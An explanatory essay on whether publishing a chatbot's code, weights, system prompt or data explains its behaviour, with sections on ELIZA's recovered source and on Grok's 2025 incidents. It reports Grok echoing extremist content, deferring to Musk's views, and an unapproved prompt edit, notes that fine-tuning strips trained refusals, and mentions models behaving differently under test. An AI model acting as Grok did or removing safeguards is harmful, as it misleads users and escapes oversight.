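# Open-source chatbots: whether publication explains their behaviour, and what it does to control over misuse

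## What can be published of a chatbot, and how its operator controls it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones, including ChatGPT, run on a language model, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A company fits these numbers to a vast amount of text so that the function can continue any text it receives. Some companies keep all of this on their own computers and let people use the chatbot over the internet. Others put part or all of it online for anyone to download, and people tend to call these chatbots "open-source". The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and pass on the source code, the human-readable text of a program.

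People claim that publishing a chatbot lets outsiders understand why it behaves as it does, and that it takes away the maker's power to stop misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) combines these claims into one trade-off: as a release moves from fully closed to fully open, outsiders can audit the system better, but the maker finds it harder to control. That seems fair as a first sketch, but a chatbot has several parts, which makers publish in different combinations, and the part that gives away the most control need not be the one that explains the most.

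### The parts of a chatbot

A maker could publish any of six things:

- The source code that runs the model turns text into numbers, does arithmetic on them with the weights, and picks each next piece of text.
- The weights are the numbers, often billions, that the model acquires in training. They hold what the model has learnt, and they determine which continuations are likely.
- The system prompt is the set of written instructions that the operator (the company running the service) places before every conversation, for instance about tone or forbidden topics.
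- The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the input, connects tools such as web search, and checks the model's actions.
- The training data are the texts, and later the sample conversations and ratings, from which the weights come.
- The training code, with its settings, fixes how the maker filters the data and adjusts the weights.

The word "chatbot" often refers to both a model and the product built around it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

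Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, after which it can continue a document but is poor at conversation. In post-training, they refine it with sample conversations and feedback on its answers. The chatbot learns most of its conversational behaviour at this stage, including refusing certain requests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy points out in *microgpt* that the algorithm stays the same when developers replace web pages with sample conversations. Someone who wants to know where a refusal came from will therefore learn little from the algorithm and has to look at the conversations and feedback.

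### How the weights determine an answer

Karpathy's *microgpt* is a 200-line program that trains a very small language model on 32,000 first names and then runs it. The model divides text into units called tokens, which here are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. At each step the program computes a score for each of the 27 tokens, converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it draws the end marker. The results are invented names such as "kamon" and "karai". Given a file of cities instead, the same code learns to invent cities.

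ChatGPT runs the same loop with a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words. Karpathy explains that the system prompt, the user's message and the reply are all tokens in one sequence, which the model completes. An instruction in the system prompt is therefore just part of the text the model continues, and nothing in the code that runs the model enforces it.

The step from scores to probabilities uses a formula called softmax, which *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (2024) places at the model's output:

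pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The source code contains this formula, and the model computes the scores by applying its weights to the text so far.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "refuse" and "answer", and a user has asked for something harmful. With one set of weights, the scores are 2 for "refuse" and 0 for "answer". Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the chance of a refusal is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. With another set of weights, the scores are 0 and 2, and the chance of a refusal is 1 / 8.39, or 12%. The code, prompt and request are the same in both cases. Someone who had read all the code would know how the scores become probabilities but not which word scores higher.

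Operators do have some settings outside the weights. One is the temperature, a number by which the program divides every score before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the gap of 2 becomes a gap of 4, and the 88% becomes 98%. That makes an existing tendency firmer without reversing it. The system prompt can reverse it, because it belongs to the input and so changes the scores, but how far a given sentence moves them depends on the weights again. (A real refusal runs to many tokens, each with its own draw, so the two-word case leaves out a good deal. It does not leave out anything that would let a reader of the code guess the scores.)

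A language model's program is far smaller than its weights. Karpathy also wrote a program in plain C that runs Llama 2, a language model from Meta. SourceForge's *llama2.c* page gives its length as 700 lines and its practical limit as a model of around 7 billion weights, while the Inference Lineage site's page on *llama2.c* gives about 973 lines. Even on the longer count, that is some 7 million weights for every line of code. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* has 117 billion weights. Line counts are a crude measure, and the software that serves millions of users is far longer than a teaching program, but according to Karpathy the additional code provides speed and scale without changing the core algorithm. That algorithm is public. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives pseudocode for running any transformer (the design behind nearly all current language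 models) that predicts the next token, including OpenAI's GPT models, whose weights OpenAI was by then withholding.

### Three senses of "understandable"

People who say that publication makes a chatbot understandable may mean that outsiders can predict what it will do, explain why it gave one particular answer, or trace a behaviour to somebody's decision. Outsiders may well be able to do one of these without being able to do the others.

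Predicting a chatbot's behaviour requires the least published material. Anyone who sends the harmful request to the toy chatbot a thousand times through the operator's own website will see about 880 refusals. Having the weights helps, because a downloaded copy stays the same and can be tested any number of times. It is harder to predict how a chatbot will respond to requests that nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues conclude that even developers often find it difficult to predict how a model will behave, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in real use.

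To explain one answer, a researcher has to find out why the score for "refuse" was 2 on this request. This requires white-box study, which examines the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list such study among the benefits of publishing weights, because some of this research is impossible without them. Even with the weights, though, researchers are still far from an explanation. Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour, but in early 2026 they did not find that such methods were commonly used or known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

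Tracing a chatbot's behaviour means finding out what people did to cause it and whether they intended it. A chatbot that avoids a political topic may do so because the operator wrote an instruction, because raters marked down answers on that topic during post-training, or because of an accident in the text the maker collected from the web. The behaviour could look the same from outside in each case, and the weights do not record anyone's intention. The evidence is in the system prompt, the training data, the training code and any documents the maker kept. Even with the data, tracing is difficult. Solaiman noted in 2023 that few tools existed for analysing datasets of this size, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still do not fully understand how the contents of the data relate to what a model can do.

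Some of the strongest advocates of openness accept that language models are harder to understand and reproduce than conventional software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts them with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed the kernel, and developers can read its source code and reliably rebuild the kernel from it. According to the initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, language models develop their behaviour in ways that are "often unpredictable and inexplicable", and their own creators struggle to repeat the training.

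### What the operator can do about misuse

An operator that runs a model on its own computers can control it in several ways. It can train the model to refuse some requests. It can add filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. It can keep logs and search them for abuse, check who its users are, and ban those who break the rules. If it finds a fault, it can correct the chatbot for every user at once or withdraw it. It can also write licence terms that forbid certain uses and give it grounds to sue.

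These controls can be bypassed. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model break its maker's policies. The loss of control from publishing a model therefore has to be measured against the imperfect control its operator would otherwise have.

Most of the controls in the list depend on requests having to pass through the operator's computers. Publishing the system prompt or the harness code does not change this. An attacker can learn the instructions, or how the filters fit together, and plan around them, but still has to send the request to the operator. Once the weights are published, requests no longer have to go through the operator. The last column of the table draws on Bengio and colleagues, Tse and colleagues, and Solaiman; the other two columns follow from where the software runs.

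| Means of control | Only the system prompt is public | Only the harness code is public | The weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain | Remain in each copy until someone trains them away |
| Filters | Remain | Remain, though outsiders can study their design | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Logs | Remain | Remain | Cover only the operator's own service |
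| Account checks and bans | Remain | Remain | Cover only the operator's own service |
| Corrections | Reach every user | Reach every user | Reach only those who choose to update |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends all use | Ends the service; the copies stay |
| Licence terms | Remain | Remain | Remain on paper; hard to enforce |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard contained in the weights, and Tse and colleagues treat them as the only one that still applies after release. They also report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo these refusals, and that an attacker can use the model itself to write the examples. In the toy case, a little fine-tuning (further training on selected data) moves the scores from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The largest models need a lot of computing power even to run, which keeps most people from fine-tuning them this way. But one capable team can do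 it and post the modified model for everyone else.

An operator that publishes a model's weights and also runs a public service can still keep logs and ban users on that service, but a banned user can download a copy of the model. Filters shipped alongside the weights are trivial to switch off, although Tse and colleagues think they are worth including because they prevent accidents and give honest developers something to build on. Download sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users but a weak one for determined users, who will find a copy elsewhere. Licence restrictions are not reliably carried over when people re-upload altered versions.

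A maker has longer-lasting control before publication, but can exercise it only once. If it filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns that material and nobody can recover it with a few rounds of fine-tuning, though a user can still paste the missing information into the conversation. The maker also chooses when to publish. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

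### The dispute over the word "open-source"

The older definition of open-source software requires a publisher to supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Nobody was sure what that form was for a language model. More than 100 participants from 27 countries worked on an answer, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, and in October 2024 the organisation's board approved version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition.

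Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The maker has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The maker must list public data and say where to get them, but may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if it describes them thoroughly. When volunteers tested existing models against a draft of the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, but Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms. OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* predicted a clash with Meta, whose models do not meet the definition.

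Other critics thought the definition too weak. A post on the organisation's own forum, *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, rejected the claim that training sets are too unwieldy for the definition to require, arguing that companies such as Amazon already host the popular ones. FOSS Force (2025), a free-software news site, went back after nearly a year to two early opponents, Amanda Brock of the trade body OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, and found that neither had changed their mind.

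The Open Source Initiative replies that practitioners do not necessarily go back to the training data when they modify a finished model, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It seems to be right about modification, since fine-tuning starts from the weights. But it also grants that the data matter for studying a model, which includes tracing a behaviour to a decision. If the maker withholds data and publishes a description instead, outsiders have to take the maker's word for what the data contained.

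The definition also affects control over misuse. Users must be free to run the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission", so a maker that wants to meet the definition can't include licence terms against misuse. A large research collective published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM but restricted some uses. The volunteers judged that BLOOM would probably meet the definition if those terms changed.

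Two narrower terms avoid most of this. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not its data and training code are public. Most models called open-source are of this kind. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation, which is a stricter requirement on data than the 2024 definition sets. European law has its own test. The argument over the broader term continues. In September the Open Source Initiative restated its position in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), and in November its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

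## ELIZA: a chatbot whose rules can be read

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, and historians usually count it as the first chatbot. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA*, the article that introduced the program, Weizenbaum (1966) claimed that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He wanted readers to see ELIZA this way, and he described it in enough detail that they could.

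If publication makes any chatbot understandable, it should be ELIZA, because people wrote all of its rules by hand and it learnt nothing from data. It consisted of a program that searched and rearranged text and a script that listed the words to look for and the phrases to reply with. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The appendix to Weizenbaum's article contains the whole DOCTOR script.

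### From a sentence to a reply

The program reads the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. As it reads, the program swaps first and second person, so that "my" becomes "your" and "you" becomes "I". It also cuts the input at commas and full stops, so it works on only a single phrase or sentence.

Each keyword has a rank, which is 0 unless the script gives a higher number. ELIZA uses the keyword with the highest rank, or the earlier one if two tie. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". The keyword "I" would lead to a dull reply that repeats the sentence. But "everybody" has a higher rank, and one of its replies is "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people very often have one person or event in mind when they say "everybody". In the DOCTOR script,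 "computer" has the highest rank, 50.

The winning keyword has a list of decomposition patterns, which the program tries in order until one fits. The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) replaces the 3 with the third part, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". Most patterns have several reassembly rules, and the program uses each in turn before repeating one.

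If the program finds no keyword, it types a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes a sentence it prepared and stored earlier.

The article includes a sample conversation, in which the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". With the script in hand, the steps are these:

1. "Well" is not a keyword, so when the program reaches the comma it deletes both.
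2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2. The program changes it to "your" and then changes "me" to "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. The first pattern for "my" requires a family word, such as "mother", somewhere after "your". The script does not list "boyfriend" as a family word, so the pattern fails.
4. The next pattern, (0 YOUR 0), requires only "your". It fits, and the third part is "boyfriend made you come here".
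5. The first reassembly rule for that pattern is (YOUR 3), which produces the reply.

The keyword "my" also triggers the memory. The program picked one of four memory rules and stored a second sentence, made of the phrase "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your" and the same third part. Twelve inputs later the user typed only "Bullies", which is not a keyword, so ELIZA typed the stored sentence. The script shows that another word that is not a keyword, such as "Tuesday", would have brought the same reply, though someone who saw only the conversation might think the program had connected bullying with the boyfriend.

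Anyone can work backwards like this from every reply in a conversation, because the words come from either the script or the user. There is good evidence that this also holds for real conversations. In the 1960s, psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital had people talk to ELIZA with a different script, called YapYap. Researchers later found the transcripts and the script in the archive of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel and, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), showed that the script reproduces the recorded conversations exactly. Nobody could do this with only the code of a modern chatbot, because what the chatbot has learnt is in its weights.

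### What the recovered program added

Weizenbaum published the method and the script but not the program, and for 55 years almost nobody outside his circle saw the source code. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had once written a copy of ELIZA, searched Weizenbaum's papers over a video call with the MIT archivist Myles Crowley. They found a printout of the code in a box of "computer conversations". *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021) reports that Weizenbaum's estate let Shrager release the code into the public domain.

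ELIZA's code is short, though how short depends on what one counts. Shrager puts the main program at about 230 lines. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) gives 411 lines for ELIZA proper, presumably with its own subroutines. These few hundred lines decide how ELIZA converses, but they do not run without a library of functions for handling lists and matching patterns. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole stack at around 2,600 lines.

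Lane and colleagues got the program running again on 21 December 2024, using software that imitates the original IBM computer and its operating system. They had to transcribe most of the code by hand, write several missing functions and correct a one-character error. About 96% of the running code is identical to the printout they found. When they gave the program the published script, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

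It failed there because the printout is older than the article. Hay (2024), a programmer who has also written a close copy of ELIZA, dates the code to March 1965, six months before Weizenbaum submitted his text. The found version lacks these features, which the article describes:

- The keyword stack keeps the other keywords of a sentence in reserve, and a rule called NEWKEY drops the current keyword and moves on to the next.
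- A rule called PRE rewrites the sentence before it passes it on to another keyword's patterns.
- A single reassembly rule can pass a sentence to another keyword. The found version can do this only in place of a whole pattern.

Ten keywords in the published script need the last of these. When the user says "You are like my father in some ways", the published reply is "What resemblance do you see". The recovered program instead types "= DIT", an instruction from the script that it could not carry out.

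The printout also contains a built-in teaching mode. If the user types a plus sign, the program stops conversing and accepts commands to add a rule, replace a reply or change a keyword's rank. The user can then return to the conversation and try out the change. Weizenbaum named ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because a "teacher" could keep improving it. Yet in the article he mentioned this mode only in passing and described a separate text editor for changing the rules. Lane and colleagues think he dropped the teaching mode once he had that editor.

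Reading the code also showed when ELIZA recalls a stored sentence. Weizenbaum had written only that this happens when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state. Shrager found that the mechanism is a counter that runs from 1 to 4 and starts again, and that the program recalls a stored sentence only at 4. At any other count, "Bullies" would have brought a stock remark. Readers of the article could therefore explain the wording of the actual reply, but not why it came at that point in the conversation.

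The other gap concerns the word "but". Weizenbaum listed only the comma and the full stop as places where the program cuts a sentence. Marino and Berry worked out that the sample conversation is possible only if the program also cuts at "but". One line in the conversation begins "You are not very aggressive but I think", and ELIZA's reply uses only the part about not being aggressive. Under the printed rules, the reply would also have included everything after "but". The mistake stayed in the documentation for decades, even though careful readers had both the article and the script.

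People who had read ELIZA's code could explain any given reply, but they could not always predict how the program would respond to a new input. Lane and colleagues discovered by running the program that a number in the input, as in "you are 999 today", makes it crash. They traced the fault to the way ELIZA uses its underlying list functions, and they think that reading the code alone was unlikely to have uncovered it.

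The old drafts of the script help more than the program does in tracing ELIZA's behaviour to somebody's decision. Hay compared the published script with two earlier ones from the printout and found that Weizenbaum had corrected a misplaced line and added six replies for the keyword "what". He thinks Weizenbaum gradually made the program better at hiding its lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan". Marino and Berry leave open whether Weizenbaum wrote every line himself. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) have looked for the code of ELIZA's more elaborate later versions but not found it.

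### People who knew it was a program

Weizenbaum's claim was about the observer as well as the program, and the evidence supports the part about the observer less well. In a 1967 article, he wrote that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and one day asked to try it. She knew she was talking to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He retold the story in his 1976 book, adding that she had watched him work for "many months".

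David Berry tried to identify Weizenbaum's secretary and describes the search in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). He went through the staff lists of Weizenbaum's research project but could not settle on a name. Later writers have often confused the secretary with the "young lady" of the sample conversation. One person who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s says they were the same woman, but Berry has found nothing to confirm it. The story about the secretary rests on Weizenbaum's word. The sample conversation is not a plain record either, since archived drafts differ from the printed text and some have corrections in Weizenbaum's handwriting.

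The story of Weizenbaum's secretary suggests that knowing ELIZA to be a mere program was not enough to stop someone from confiding in it. It does not quite show that users confided in ELIZA even after learning how it worked, though people often cite it as proof of this. She had watched Weizenbaum program for months, but that is not the same as reading his script, and there is no record of how much he explained to her. The story is also about only one person, and it comes from Weizenbaum, who went on to build an argument on it.

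The 1966 article has a better explanation of why the effect might survive. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies most of the understanding, by crediting the other party with knowledge and with reasons for each question. A person can do this while knowing that the question came from a template. If that is right, the rules explain why ELIZA typed a given sentence but not how it affected the reader. Weizenbaum noted that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he saw a danger in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret machines, research he never carried out.

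### Copies beyond the author's reach

Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, read the 1966 article soon after it appeared. He later recalled thinking, "I bet I could write something to do that." Weizenbaum had predicted this reaction nearly word for word. Cosell then wrote his own version in Lisp, the programming language that most artificial intelligence researchers were adopting. His firm was helping to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and according to Shrager, Cosell's version spread through that network to universities.

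In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed Shrager's own copy of ELIZA, written in BASIC, a simple language that came with most home computers. It took up only a couple of pages, and the Apple II and two other popular home computers went on sale that year, so their owners could type it in themselves. Hundreds of further versions followed. The podcast CoRecursive mentions one inside the text editor Emacs.

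Cosell and Shrager both told Marino and Berry's team that they had never seen the original source code. They didn't need it, because almost everything people recognised as ELIZA was in the script, which the article printed in full, and a competent programmer could rebuild the rest from the description. There is no sign that Weizenbaum withheld the program to control it, but doing so would have given him very little control.

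People who knew ELIZA through copies did not always understand the original. Cosell's Lisp version became so common that for decades people believed ELIZA had been written in Lisp. Berry and colleagues add that the Lisp and BASIC versions led people to treat the therapist script, DOCTOR, as the whole of ELIZA, though Weizenbaum had meant it as one script among many. Most copies also lack the teaching mode.

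Weizenbaum had no way to withdraw any of this. A programmer at a Californian research company moved ELIZA to a computer there and talked to a writer from *Playboy*. A former colleague of the programmer recalls, in a note on Shrager's page, that the resulting article horrified Weizenbaum and that therapists rang up offering to help improve the program. The idea of using such programs for treatment troubled Weizenbaum most. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, his former collaborator, promoted it, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people would pay a few dollars to talk to a computer therapist. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea". He could only argue against it, as he did in his 1976 book. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, answered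 that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people, so the two men disagreed about whether this was misuse at all.

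## Grok: published instructions that explained some behaviour

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. People can use it on its own website or get a public reply by tagging it in a post on X, Musk's social network. After each of four incidents in 2025, people looked for an explanation in Grok's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Like ELIZA's script, a system prompt is a text that anyone can read, but it doesn't fix the wording of replies as that script did. The language model's weights determine how far an instruction changes an answer.

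### February and May: two unapproved edits

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the reasoning referred to an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had not yet published its prompts, but it did not stop Grok from repeating them.

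Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see "what it is we're asking Grok to do" (quoted in Simon Willison, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*).

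Of the four cases, this one best supports openness. The instruction explained why Grok ignored certain sources and showed that this was deliberate. Babuschkin's statement is the only evidence of who wrote it and whether Musk knew.

In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt for the Grok bot that replies to people on X. The bot began bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had bypassed the company's review process and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

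The wording of the instruction that circulated came from Grok itself. *Make The Prompt Public*, an article by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prints this wording, in which Grok is told to accept the claim as real and reflect it in its replies "even if the query is unrelated". The forecasters warn that Grok may have made this up, and mention a suspicion that the command came through a connected tool rather than the prompt. When the broadcaster CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence until the operator confirms it, as Babuschkin did in February.

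Even if the wording is right, it explains the replies only in part. It accounts well for why Grok raised the subject under a post about baseball. But the baseball reply, which Czopek quotes, called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had found it to be imagined. That is a good deal less than accepting it as real. (The instruction also asked Grok to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, so the model had some room.)

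xAI then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code along with the history of every change. It also promised that employees would no longer be able to change a prompt without review, and that staff would watch for bad answers around the clock.

### July: the antisemitic posts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. By the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported users' complaints in *Fortune*. The same day, Grok posted insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, recommended Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that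 evening.

The two new lines were an obvious possible cause to anyone who followed the repository. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, guessed on 10 July that they had caused the problem.

Within two days xAI blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces its statement. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought in a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI no longer intended to use. They stayed active for 16 hours. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It ended up with three:

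- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement above its values and echo whatever extremism was already in a thread.

The timing fits Czopek's report that Grok began disowning the posts at around 6 pm in New York, sixteen hours after 11 pm the previous night in California. But Willison pointed out that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed, appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The repository did contain another plausible cause, which xAI did not blame. The unpublished lines had been in use for almost nine hours when the *Fortune* story about the published ones appeared.

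xAI also insisted that the fault lay in the prompt and not in the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Musk did not keep to this. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he also blamed the foundation model, the trained model that the chatbot runs on. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, found it credulous to blame a prompt update, because a small change of prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism.

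xAI and Bicking may both be right. If the ablations were sound, these lines set off the behaviour in this model. They do not show that the same lines would do so in a model with different weights. Outsiders could not repeat the ablations on the bot itself, and they have to trust xAI about which lines mattered. xAI evidently did not think that the line about political incorrectness was to blame, since it kept a version of it, adding that such claims need empirical evidence.

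### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The log of its reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, after which it answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked about the same conflict and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports similar searches for abortion and the First Amendment, but none when someone asked for the best type of mango.

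No published instruction told Grok to look up Musk's views. The prompt did not mention Musk, and for controversial questions it called for sources that represent all parties. Willison also got Grok to print the instructions for its search tool, which did not mention Musk either. His best guess was that the model had information that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owns xAI, so it often looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion.

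Small changes to the question greatly changed Grok's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and gave a long answer with a comparison table, despite being asked for one word. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Nobody could have predicted these differences from the published prompt.

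xAI's explanation, on 15 July, came close to Willison's guess. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the published prompt: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also found a second correction. When users asked for Grok's surname, it had searched the web, found a viral meme and called itself MechaHitler. xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases, and later appended the words "even when asked".

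In this episode, the published prompt helped mainly by showing that xAI had not ordered the searches there, assuming the text was complete. The reasoning log revealed the searches, but it does not show how training gave the model this habit. The published prompt explains more about Grok after the correction than before it, because it now contains a rule against the fault.

### What a published prompt leaves out

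Grok's published files are templates. In the one that the AI Futures Project prints, the line about searching the web appears only if a setting leaves search on, and the line about memory only if another setting turns memory on. The software makes these choices when a conversation starts, so someone reading the template doesn't know what went into its slots. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found one slot in the prompt of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which holds the current date and time. The date is harmless, but a program can insert any text in this way. The instructions that xAI blamed in July also came in through code.

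Anthropic publishes a core prompt but not the blocks that its software adds for particular tools and features. Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that lets it end a conversation with an abusive user. The published prompt no longer mentioned the tool, but Claude described detailed rules for it and attributed them to one of the unpublished blocks.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compares Anthropic's official prompts for five Claude models with leaked copies to measure how much the official text leaves out. The official prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the additional text concerns tools. Safety rules make up 34.5% of the official versions but 8.9% of the leaked ones, so someone who reads only what Anthropic publishes will overestimate how much of the prompt is about safety. The percentages are rough because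 they come from a simple word-matching program that sorted 35 of 48 test passages correctly.

Developers who build on another company's model write their own system prompt, but they may not see any instructions the company adds before it. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, although he had not supplied the date. He concluded that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt.

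Some behaviour depends on settings outside the prompt. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's tool for programmers, could upload the entire folder in which they ran it. Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026) recounts one user's report that the tool had uploaded their passwords, documents and photos to xAI's storage. xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code, more than 840,000 lines. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that the upload code is still there, turned off by a switch on xAI's servers, so in theory the company could turn it back on without updating anyone's program. The published code also contains a prompt for sub-agents, helpers that handle parts of a job, which includes an instruction not to reveal that prompt to users.

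Even a complete prompt would not show how the model responds to it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested two releases of Grok with the same conversations about abortion. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question. In July, Grok 4.3 took one with 34% of the users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The audit could not establish whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of training. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody can test it further.

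### What outsiders could still do with the text

Because xAI had published Grok's instructions, Willison could compare the company's July statement with the repository's history and see that they did not match. Without the repository, the statement would have been the only account of the instructions available to outsiders.

Outsiders can also track changes to published prompts. Anthropic keeps its old prompts online, and Willison runs a program that checks them daily and lists the differences. In September 2026 the program found a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Anthropic did not say that the lawsuit prompted the change, but the timing is good evidence that it did.

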